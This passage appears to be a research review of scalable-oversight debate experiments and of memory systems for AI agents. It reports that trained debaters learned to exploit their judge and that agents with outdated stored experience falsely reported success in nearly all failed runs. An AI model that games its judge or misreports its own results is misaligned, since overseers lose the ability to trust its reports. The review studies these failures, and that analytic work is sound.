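Rebuttals should matter more when the critic is wrong, since they let the proposer defend a correct answer. In one puzzle, the critic claimed that a row of the proposed grid contained a 7. The proposer quoted the row, which had no 7, but the critic repeated the claim. A judge that reads only the first statement would have to notice the mistake without the proposer's help. False objections to right answers were rare on the puzzles (0.8% to 1.7% of the critics' decisions) but reached 10.7% on code.

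Training might also make rebuttals more valuable, because debaters rewarded for winning have a reason to mislead. Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts only with untrained debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews two attempts this year to train with debate. In one, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found less reward hacking than with an ordinary AI judge. In the other, Wells, Velja and colleagues found better answers in mathematics, but their debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

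### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whichever debater agreed with them. The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues tested this with ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, each pair containing one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair, over three turns of at most 100 words.

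The study controlled for prior belief by questioning each participant before and after a debate. Participants first answered a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Carro and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of people who got this question right and wrong. Participants then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research, and chose again after reading the debate. Each person judged only one debate, so nothing learned from one could affect another.

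Among 92 people who judged debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = .028, below the conventional .05 threshold). In a separate group of 80 people who each questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultants defended an assigned answer, which was often false.

The changes of mind are more informative than the totals. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who started wrong switched to the right answer (a recovery rate of 35%), and 4 of the 38 who started right switched to the wrong one (a harm rate of 11%). With a consultant, the rates were 41% and 44%, so people who started right were about as likely to switch as people who started wrong. The consultant group's average confidence also rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

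These results support debate, though they don't show that people judged well afterwards. Guessing would score 50%, and with 92 people, a result of 57.6% is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 67%. The debate group also started below 50%, so even random switching would have raised its score a little. Prior beliefs also remained influential. Among people who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the false statement.

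Several judges may do better than one, as Irving and colleagues suggested. Carro and colleagues grouped participants in threes after the experiment and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate in a chat room did not improve their individual accuracy.

Model judges started with much more knowledge, and debate had mixed effects on them.

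| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

The loss for Claude Sonnet 4 falls just short of statistical significance, so it may be chance. The loss for Gemma-3-4B is clear, and with debate it did no better than guessing. The evidence for GPT-5.2's gain is weaker than it looks, because each pair of statements was debated twice, with the debaters' order reversed, and the test appears to treat the two debates as independent.

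Starting accuracy could explain much of the difference between people and models. At the human recovery and harm rates, debate breaks even for a judge that starts at 77% accuracy. A judge with those rates that started at 85.3%, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, would be expected to lose about 4 points. The study's title therefore overstates the contrast. A fairer comparison would use questions on which the models, like the people, start near 50%.

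Carro and colleagues tried to create such a test by instructing models to hold true or false general beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 then moved further towards whichever belief it had been given, and its accuracy with false beliefs fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. But the prompt told the models both to keep their assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so these results partly measure how each model handled conflicting instructions.

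Ten topics are also a narrow basis for conclusions about debate in general. The ten pairs of statements within each topic depend on the same general fact, so the 100 pairs are not 100 separate tests. In all ten topics, the true position is that the development has happened or is under way. A judge who always sided with the more optimistic debater would therefore have scored close to 100%, and a debater can easily encourage this by citing a real example such as Concorde. No outside experts checked the statements, and at least one general claim, that 3D printing has made it possible to manufacture human organs, is open to dispute.

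The study is good evidence that a short debate can correct some people's mistakes about unfamiliar facts. But those facts are easy to look up, and oversight is hardest when no reference gives the answer and the judge must follow a long chain of reasoning. A stronger test would include topics where the optimistic claim is false and problems that the judges could not solve with a search engine.

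## How systems record and reuse lessons

Critique and debate don't save anything for the next task. If a critic finds a bug in a model's code today, the model can write the same bug tomorrow. Stored memory is meant to prevent this by saving text or code from one task for use in a later one.

Some systems store facts about a user, for example that she is vegetarian or prefers short replies. The user can easily tell whether such a fact is right. Other systems store instructions for doing a task, which researchers call procedural memory. Instructions are harder to check, because someone has to compare how well later tasks go with and without them.

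Systems store four kinds of material: trajectories, lessons, reusable code and conversation summaries. Suppose an agent has to find the date of a customer's first purchase in an online shop, and it reports the wrong date because it checked only a table of recent orders. The trajectory is a complete record of that attempt, but it is long and mostly irrelevant to other tasks. A lesson is shorter, such as "open the full order history, because the recent-orders table leaves out older purchases". Reusable code could be a small program that opens the full history and returns the earliest date. A conversation summary replaces the earlier part of a long session so that the agent can keep working within its context window, but it may omit a detail the agent needs later.

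### One failed task, step by step

*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to buy Apple shares and made up the current price instead of looking it up. The test software checks the agent's function calls and their results, so it marked the task as failed.

Their system, ReMe, had the agent try each of a set of practice tasks eight times. A model then studied the best and worst attempts at each task to find the step that made an attempt succeed, the earliest step that led to a failure, and the difference between the two attempts. One resulting lesson applies when a user wants to "place an order for a stock but without providing a ...". It recommends "first retrieving the current stock price" with a function called `get_stock_info`, then placing the order at that price. The lesson describes an attempt that worked, so it came from a success on a similar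 task rather than from the Apple failure.

Before storing a lesson, ReMe uses a model to check whether it is accurate and specific enough to act on, and discards it if it nearly repeats an existing one. ReMe files each lesson under the situation in which to use it. It then compares each new task with those situations and adds the five closest lessons to the prompt. With these lessons, the agent looked up the price of Apple shares before placing the order, and the task succeeded.

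ReMe also counts how often it retrieves each lesson and how often the task then succeeds. After at least five retrievals, it deletes any lesson with a success rate of 50% or less. This rule could remove useful lessons about hard tasks, because it doesn't compare that rate with the agent's success rate without the lesson. For example, it would delete a lesson that raised success from 10% to 40%.

### Finding the right lesson

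Most of these systems search by similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers (1,024 of them in ReMe), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists a and b, the software computes

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and |a| is the length of a as an arrow from the origin. With lists of just two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Similar texts can still call for different actions. A request to cancel an order for Apple shares resembles a request to place one.

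*Reflexion* uses a simpler rule, keeping only the agent's latest few reflections. This works when the agent retries one task, but a system that handles many tasks would soon lose lessons it still needs. Similarity search ignores age, so it may return advice about a website that has since changed. A developer can combine recency and similarity by lowering an entry's similarity score slightly as it gets older.

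Missing a relevant lesson lowers an agent's accuracy, and so does retrieving an irrelevant one. Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks without memory, 70% with a relevant lesson and 45% with an irrelevant one, and that a relevant lesson exists for 40% of tasks. Perfect retrieval would find all of those lessons and return nothing for the other tasks, giving an accuracy of 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58%. If the search finds the right lesson for only 30% of tasks and returns an irrelevant one for the rest, accuracy is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 45 = 52.5%. Missed lessons account for 2 of the 5.5 points lost, and irrelevant lessons account for the other 3.5.

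In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) varied how many past tasks an agent drew lessons from, and tested it on 187 tasks in a simulated online shop. The agent succeeded on 39.0% of tasks without memory and 49.7% with lessons from the most similar past task. Success fell to 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4% with lessons from two, three and four past tasks. In ReMe, performance rose with the number of retrieved lessons and then levelled off. Cao and colleagues chose to retrieve five, and warn that retrieving too many can make performance worse. The two results are closer than they look, because each past task in *ReasoningBank* can supply up to three lessons.

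The way lessons were indexed made less difference. ReMe tested four ways, including by the original task description and by a few keywords, and their success rates were within about two percentage points of one another for each model size.

### The designs of 2023

*Reflexion* uses its lessons to retry the same task, so they don't have to apply anywhere else. In its reflection on the mug task described earlier, the agent blamed the order of the steps, but on the successful second attempt it again picked up the mug before switching on the lamp. The reminder of the lamp's location probably helped, but it would be useless in another room.

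In the simulated household, Shinn and colleagues had the agent reflect and start again if it kept repeating an action without effect or took more than 30 actions. The environment signalled when a task was complete. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, 22 percentage points more than an agent that restarted without reflecting. Both agents got extra attempts, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reflections fairly well.

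The results were worse when the agent's own checks were unreliable. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, *Reflexion* scored 77.1%, lower than the 80.1% GPT-4 scored alone. The agent judged its programs with tests it had written, and about 16% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval. On 100 shopping requests in a simulated store, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving and wrote no helpful reflections.

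*Voyager* (2023) stored reusable code. Its agent chose its own tasks in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), a critic model checked whether each task had succeeded and, if not, gave feedback for another attempt. The agent saved successful programs in a skill library. It could build later programs from them and use the library in a new Minecraft world. Code is more exact than written advice, but it is harder to carry over to a different game because it depends on the functions it calls.

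The agent in *ExpeL* (2023) gathered experience on training tasks, extracted general insights and kept them in its prompt for separate evaluation tasks. It did better than agents without those insights, including in one experiment where the insights came from a different set of tasks. All the insights fit in the prompt, so the agent did not need to search for the relevant ones, although according to the paper, longer-lived agents would probably need to.

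### Lessons from self-judged attempts

*ReasoningBank* starts with no memories and adds lessons as it works through tasks one at a time. After each task, the model that did the work reads the trajectory and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It then writes up to three lessons about what worked or what to avoid. The prompt for a later task tells the agent to discuss whether each retrieved lesson is relevant before it acts, so it can ignore a poor match.

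Ouyang and colleagues tested this on 684 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. They compared the method with Synapse, which stores past trajectories, and AWM, which stores common sequences of steps. The final scores came from WebArena's own checks rather than the agent's verdicts.

| Model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
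| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 54.0% to 57.4%. These models are old by now, and the training of stronger ones may already cover some of what these lessons contain.

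In the paper's purchase-date task, described earlier, the agent with a stored hint opened the full order history and found the right date. In another case, the agent had to buy well-reviewed men's shoes. It took 29 steps without memory because it could not find the right filter, and 10 with a lesson about choosing the product category first.

Memory also compared well with spending more computation on each task. On the shop tasks, a single attempt with memory scored 49.7%, while five attempts without memory scored 42.2% when the model chose the best one itself. At least one of those five attempts was right on 52.4% of tasks, so they would have beaten the single attempt with memory if a perfect verifier had chosen among them.

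The agent's verdicts were right 72.7% of the time on the shop tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy and found that success rates were similar when the judge was 70% to 90% accurate and highest when it was 100% accurate. An incorrect verdict may do limited harm because a failed attempt can still contain sensible steps. Learning from failures as well as successes raised the score from 46.5% to 49.7%, a difference of about six tasks.

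The evidence that lessons transfer between websites is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues emphasise the gain on WebArena tasks that involve several sites, but each model completed only one or two more of these 29 tasks with *ReasoningBank* than without memory. On Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, *ReasoningBank* raised the share of steps Gemini 2.5 Flash got right in unfamiliar subject areas from 31.9% to 36.6%, but the model still completed only 1.6% of the tasks, up from 1.0% without memory.

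### A playbook built from small edits

*ReasoningBank* simply adds new lessons to its collection. Some other systems keep a single set of notes and have a model rewrite all of it after each task, which can destroy information. In one run of such a system, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single rewrite. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*.

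The ACE method stores short entries in a playbook. One copy of the model attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it, another extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into proposed changes. An ordinary program then makes the changes, so the model never rewrites the whole playbook. The program also removes near-duplicate entries. Each entry has counters for how often the model marked it helpful or harmful.

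The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, and on two financial tasks, FiNER and Formula. In FiNER, the model chooses among 139 labels for items in company filings, and in Formula it does calculations with financial data. The AppWorld column gives the average of that benchmark's four scores.

| Playbook | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
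| None | 42.4% | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| Built in advance, with correct answers | 59.4% | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| Built in advance, without correct answers | 57.2% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Built during the test, without correct answers | 56.1% | 67.3% | 78.5% |

On AppWorld, the agent learned almost as well without the correct answers because faulty code often fails visibly when it runs. A wrong label in FiNER produces no error message. Without the answers, ACE barely improved accuracy on FiNER when it built the playbook in advance, and it lowered accuracy when it built the playbook during the test. Accuracy on Formula improved even without the answers, perhaps because a model can recheck a calculation more easily than a label.

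Zhang and colleagues argue that models benefit from long, detailed notes and can pick out the relevant parts, though they accept that some tasks need only a short instruction, such as a number puzzle that one rule can solve. The shop results, where more lessons made the agent worse, seem to contradict their argument. But ACE removes repetition from its playbook, which covers a single kind of work, while lessons retrieved from separate tasks may conflict. The experiments also used different models, so they do not settle whether longer notes help.

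Caching makes a long playbook cheaper to use, because the provider can reuse its processing of text that stays the same between requests. In a test with GPT-5.1, caching covered 91.8% of input tokens and cut the input bill by 82.6%. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later method that improves the procedure for writing the notes as well as the notes themselves. The paper reports that this method reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts.

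### Practising first, then updating

ReMe collects lessons from practice tasks and can update them during use. Cao and colleagues tested it on AppWorld and on BFCL-V3, which measures how well models call functions over several turns. The fixed version uses only the lessons from practice. The dynamic version also adds lessons from successful test tasks and deletes lessons that fail the 50% rule. If a test task fails, the agent can reflect and retry up to three times, and it keeps the new lesson only if a retry succeeds. The table gives average success over four attempts per task.

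| Model and benchmark | No memory | ReMe, fixed | ReMe, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, BFCL-V3 | 40.3% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, BFCL-V3 | 48.7% | 51.9% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, BFCL-V3 | 54.6% | 56.1% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AppWorld | 15.0% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, AppWorld | 22.6% | 25.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | 27.2% | 31.5% | 42.0% |

ReMe beat two existing memory systems, A-Mem and LangMem, in all of these comparisons. On AppWorld, A-Mem and LangMem often did worse than having no memory.

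The fixed version measures the effect of practice more cleanly. The dynamic version appears to use the benchmark's grades on the test tasks, which a deployed agent might not have. If it carried lessons from one of the four attempts to the next, it could also have learned from earlier attempts at the same question. These details matter because most of the improvement on AppWorld came from updating during the test.

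Cao and colleagues also claim that Qwen3-8B with ReMe outperforms the larger Qwen3-14B without it. The smaller model was more likely to succeed at least once in four attempts, averaged over the two benchmarks (55.0% against 54.7%), but its average success rate per attempt was still slightly lower (34.9% against 35.6%).

A weaker model can gain more from lessons written by a stronger model than from its own. Qwen3-8B scored 40.3% on BFCL-V3 without memory, 44.5% with lessons it had written itself, 46.3% with lessons from Qwen3-14B and 47.8% with lessons from Qwen3-32B. A developer could therefore pay for a large model once to write the lessons, then use a small one for routine tasks.

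Qwen3-8B scored 44.3% after adding lessons only from successful new attempts, but 40.8% after adding lessons from every new attempt, which was barely better than having no memory. *ReasoningBank* did find gains from lessons about single failures, but it used stronger models on different tasks. A model may need to be fairly capable to explain a failure from one example.

Like revision, memory can cause new failures as well as fix existing ones. Without memory, Qwen3-8B failed 62 of the 150 test tasks in BFCL-V3. ReMe fixed 17 of those and caused 2 new failures, a recovery rate of 27% and a harm rate of about 2%. That harm rate is much lower than in most of the self-critique experiments. Some of these changes would have happened by chance if the agent had run again.

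### When a lesson pays for itself

Storing lessons is worthwhile if similar tasks recur, something can judge the outcomes well enough, and the benefit exceeds the cost of writing and reading the lessons. If a lesson takes w tokens to write, adds c tokens to each prompt and saves s tokens of work each time the agent uses it, it saves tokens overall after n uses if

n × (s − c) > w.

In *ReasoningBank*, a task took about 50,800 tokens without memory. With memory, the agent's own work took about 49,300, or 1,500 fewer, even though the lessons made its prompts longer. Judging the outcome and writing new lessons took another 3,700, so the total rose by about 4%. At that rate, the lessons from one task would have to help with three later tasks to save tokens overall.

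The agent also succeeded more often with memory, so tokens are only part of the benefit. Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 108,700 tokens per success on WebArena with memory and 125,500 without it, calculated by dividing tokens per task by the success rate. With ReMe, Qwen3-8B took slightly longer, averaging 24.0 seconds per AppWorld task instead of 21.4. A system could save tokens and time by writing fewer lessons once new ones stop helping, but it would then adapt more slowly when the tasks change.

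### Memory in deployed assistants and coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with a fresh context window. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two ways to carry knowledge between sessions. Users write instructions, such as coding standards and project structure, in files called CLAUDE.md. The model writes its own notes, called auto memory, based on the user's corrections and preferences. These notes can also include build commands and debugging findings, so they mix procedures with facts about the user.

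Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of auto memory at the start of each session, according to Anthropic. A note further down may go unread even if it is the most relevant one. Anthropic also warns that the model treats both kinds of memory as context rather than as enforced rules, so the agent could still delete a database despite a note forbidding it. To block an action reliably, the user has to set up a hook, a check that runs before the agent uses a tool.

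Users can see and edit this memory as ordinary text files. The command `/memory` shows the loaded instruction files, opens the memory folder and can switch auto memory off, according to BestHub's third-party guide *Understanding Claude Code’s Project Memory*. When a long session outgrows the context window, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) notes that it then reloads auto memory and the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk. An instruction the user gave only in conversation is lost unless the summary includes it.

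ChatGPT's memory mostly stores information about the user. It can save details on request or automatically, and it can also draw on past chats. OpenAI says saved memories remain until the user deletes them, while details drawn from past chats can change as the system updates what it treats as useful. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports OpenAI's claim that factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. Factual recall doesn't measure whether the system's answers become more useful.

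Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and see the sources behind a personalised reply, though not every account has all these controls. The summary may not list everything the memory feature can use, according to AI Toolbox, a vendor that checked its guide against OpenAI's help pages in September 2026. A temporary chat creates no new memories, but it can use existing ones unless the user chooses an unpersonalised chat at the start.

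Removing a fact from ChatGPT can take several steps. Turning off saved memory doesn't delete anything, and deleting a chat doesn't delete a memory saved from it. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the original chat, then remove the information from the memory summary, other chats, stored files and connected apps. The change can take time to reach the whole system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

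## Stored lessons that are wrong, outdated or unsafe

Deleting a wrong lesson may not remove the error, just as deleting a memory in ChatGPT can leave the same fact in an old chat. The agent may already have followed the lesson on other tasks, and the system may have saved those trajectories. A model that later draws lessons from them can infer the same wrong rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

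Suppose an agent follows the bad lesson from the earlier programming example, "always add 1 to the limit", on ten later tasks. Some of the tasks, such as adding the numbers from 1 to n, need the extra 1. In the others it does no harm, because the loop stops as soon as it finds its target. All ten tasks succeed, and their trajectories go into memory. A developer then notices the lesson and deletes it. The next time a model studies the trajectories, it finds ten successful programs that add 1 to the limit, and it may well write the rule down again.

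Wang and colleagues divide the risk into three parts. Each time the system writes a new lesson,

chance that an error returns this way = q × α × η.

Here q is the chance that the model reads at least one trajectory from a run that had a faulty lesson in its prompt. If it does, α is the chance that it writes a faulty lesson, and η is the chance that the system then stores that lesson. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the system has a 10% chance of storing a new faulty lesson on each occasion, and an 88% chance of storing at least one over twenty independent occasions. Deleting only the original lesson leaves q unchanged, because the trajectories remain. Excluding those trajectories reduces q to zero. Halving η with a stricter check on new lessons would cut the 88% to 64%.

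Evidence on how often errors return in practice is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as faulty if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it did not. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve some lessons mainly for hard tasks, so a flagged lesson could be sound. The published figures also omit the number of lessons in each group.

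### Keeping trajectories, lessons or both

The main experiment compared memories that stored trajectories, lessons or both. Agents using Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next or Gemma-4-31B worked in a simulated household, an online shop and a set of elementary science experiments. In each of ten rounds, they attempted 50 training tasks and updated their memory. After each round, Wang and colleagues froze the memory and tested the agents on separate tasks.

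They also tested their own method, Anti-Persistence, which stores trajectories but no lessons. For each new task, it retrieves similar trajectories, usually up to five. It either shows them to the agent directly or has a model turn them into advice, such as a plan based on past successes or a list of mistakes to avoid. A selector chooses between these options based on how well each worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for options that need an extra model call. The system discards the advice after the task.

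The table gives success rates after the tenth round. The averages cover all nine combinations of model and task.

| Memory | Average | Llama-4-Scout, household | Gemma-4-31B, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 29.3% | 44.2% |
| ExpeL | 45.0% | 7.2% | 51.3% |
| Reflexion | 52.9% | 46.7% | 44.5% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% | 42.7% | 46.7% |
| Trajectories only | 53.5% | 41.6% | 51.7% |
| Both | 49.3% | 33.3% | 56.3% |
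| Anti-Persistence | 59.9% | 54.7% | 54.1% |

All the memory methods beat having no memory on average, but some did much worse than no memory in particular cases. With ExpeL's stored insights, Llama-4-Scout succeeded on only 7.2% of household tasks, compared with 29.3% without memory. The same method raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate from 72.7% to 96.7%, so the effect depends heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues do not establish why Llama-4-Scout did so badly. When it had both lessons and trajectories on the science tasks, it averaged only 1.15 model calls per task, which suggests that it often stopped almost immediately.

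Storing only lessons and storing both lessons and trajectories each did worse than storing only trajectories in seven of the nine combinations. A more direct test kept Anti-Persistence's temporary advice for later tasks instead of discarding it, and success rates fell in all four settings. With Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, the rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its score without memory. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. This is good evidence that saving such advice can do harm, but the harm may come from applying advice to tasks it doesn't fit rather than from reproducing errors.

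Anti-Persistence did not always score highest. With Gemma-4-31B, Reflexion scored 98.0% on the household tasks and Anti-Persistence 97.3%, and storing both kinds of material worked better on the science tasks. Part of Anti-Persistence's lead may also come from well-chosen settings. When the selector gave old results full weight instead of slightly less, Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate on household tasks fell from 96.0% to 88.7%, about the same as ExpeL's 88.0%.

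Cleaning up stored lessons had mixed results. AutoRefine scores each lesson by how often the agent used it and how often the agent succeeded when it did. It regularly deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the lessons that have been used enough to judge. AutoRefine did worse than plain lesson storage in six of the nine combinations, but it also wrote and retrieved lessons differently, so the deletions may not be the cause. In an online-shop test with Qwen3-Coder-Next, having GPT-5.5 check each new lesson before storing it raised success from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the checked lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

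Wrong lessons did little immediate damage in a small test on AppWorld. Across 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is about one task. The agent could not draw new lessons from the resulting trajectories, so the test did not measure any damage that builds up over time.

### Tools that change without warning

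A lesson that was right when an agent learned it can become wrong when a tool changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models and a simple calendar, task list and mail service. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. An agent completed a task on one version, then did a similar task on either the same version or the other. In comparison runs, the agent did only the second task.

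In one test, the agent learned to list a meeting's participants in a field called `attendees`. The service then renamed the field `guests`, but the agent still used `attendees`, even though the new tool definition in its prompt showed the change. The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and saved a meeting without participants. The agent reported that it had scheduled the meeting.

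Real services have similar inconsistencies. In Todoist, a task-list service, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others. Documentation may also give a number's range without its meaning, for example that priority is an integer from 1 to 4. Xu and colleagues tested four changes with incomplete documentation of this kind. The first request included what the numbers meant in that version, so the agent's experience supplied the missing fact. Agents succeeded in 63% of final tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience.

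The 63% came largely from guessing. Agents without experience always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0.

On these figures, an agent that relies on unchecked experience succeeds with probability 1 − 0.77p, where p is the chance that the tool has changed. Relying on experience is worthwhile when this exceeds 63%, which requires p to be below 0.37/0.77, or about 48%. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, so experience could add little accuracy. After a change, experienced agents succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time.

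The agent rarely reported these failures. In failed runs with outdated experience, it reported success in 347 of 348 with complete documentation and 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation. A memory system that relied on such reports would store the failed runs as successes and could draw new lessons from them.

Experienced agents failed mainly because they stopped checking the documentation. When only the documentation listed the right fields, agents without experience searched it in every run, while agents with experience searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. More outdated experience lowered the success rate, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

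Xu and colleagues also varied where the experience was stored, in tasks that depended on it, such as inviting "my review panel" to a meeting. Outdated experience lowered the success rate by 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, 30 when the agent had saved a script and a note, 27 when it had a memory file and 20 when it retrieved parts of that file. The agent still succeeded 47% to 76% of the time with outdated experience, compared with at most 10% without any. Deleting the whole memory would have been a mistake, because it still held facts that the task needed.

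### Which remedies worked

The next table shows what happened when Xu and colleagues gave agents with outdated experience extra information or instructions. They tested some remedies only with complete documentation. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that come before the conversation.

| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
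|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | Not tested | |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | 4.0 | Not tested | |
| The same instruction, next to the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| The documentation itself, next to the request | 99% | 2.9 | Not tested | |
| Service returns the saved record after every change | 79% | 4.6 | Not tested | |
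| Instruction to check the saved result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

An instruction to read the documentation worked only when it appeared next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. When the instruction was in the system prompt, agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones. Putting the documentation itself next to the request needed the fewest model calls, though it makes the prompt longer even when nothing has changed.

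Checking the saved result was the only remedy that helped much with incomplete documentation. It adds considerable overhead, since agents with valid experience needed only about three calls per task, but it is very effective when agents do it. In one set of tests with complete documentation, 281 runs used the outdated format. Of the 97 that then read back the result, 94 recovered. Of the 184 that did not, 183 failed.

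Agents also copied checks from their history. After a change, they succeeded 88% of the time when the researchers had written an earlier task that included reading back the result, compared with 46% when the agent had done the earlier task itself. A lesson such as "create the event, then read it back" may therefore stay useful longer than one that records only how to create the event. Xu and colleagues tested this with conversations, so it may work less well with stored notes.

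The services in these tests were simple, and each changed in one detail without producing an error message. A real change may produce one, which would give the agent a reason to recheck what it had stored. The tests also left out the largest commercial models. One of the six models tested, Qwen3.8-Flash, checked its result after every change it made and nearly always recovered, so the failure isn't inevitable.

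### Checking a lesson against its source

A wrong lesson may be easier to catch if the agent can see the run it came from. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and attributed 52% of the failures to a stored item the agent had followed. In 20% of all the failures, the item itself was wrong. In other failures, the agent applied a sound item to the wrong situation, misused it or overlooked a better one.

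One wrong lesson, about a household task like the mug and lamp task described earlier, was that the task ended once the object was beside the lit lamp. The run that produced the lesson contradicted it, but an agent that saw only the lesson could not have known this.

The WikiTrace system links each lesson to the full trajectory of the run it came from and to a summary of why that run succeeded or failed. The agent starts with all the lessons in its prompt. It is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks a needed detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails.

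With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average score on eight test sets was 79.5% without memory and between 80.3% and 81.7% with three existing methods, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank. WikiTrace raised it to 87.0% with lessons alone and 90.2% with lessons and links. Adding the links increased the cost per task by 17%. About half of their 3.2-point benefit came from two Minecraft crafting tests, where results varied widely between trials.

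The links may not account for all of the improvement, because agents without links also lacked the instruction to check sources. On the text-based tests, WikiTrace did better even in runs where the agent never opened a source. In those runs, the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons, so the instruction may have made it more selective. When agents did open a source, doing so changed their plan 43% of the time.

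Lee and colleagues also measured memory's harm rate on tasks that the agent usually solved without memory. The rate was 4.5% with WikiTrace and 6.5% with WikiTrace's lessons alone. When the agent ran again without memory, it failed 9.7% of those tasks. A developer who compared one run with memory to one run without it could therefore mistake ordinary variation for harm.

Stored lessons helped more in WikiTrace than in most of the tests by Wang and colleagues. The models, the tasks and the way the memory grew all differed. WikiTrace built its memory once, from runs without memory, so a faulty lesson could not affect the runs that later lessons came from.

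A link to its source lets an agent check a lesson, but the lesson may still be wrong because the summary of why a run failed may be wrong. Links also offer little protection when a tool changes. For example, the source of the `attendees` lesson would still show the old field working. As the memory grows, putting every lesson in the prompt becomes impractical, and a search for relevant lessons could miss the one the agent needs.

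### How ordinary experience weakens refusals

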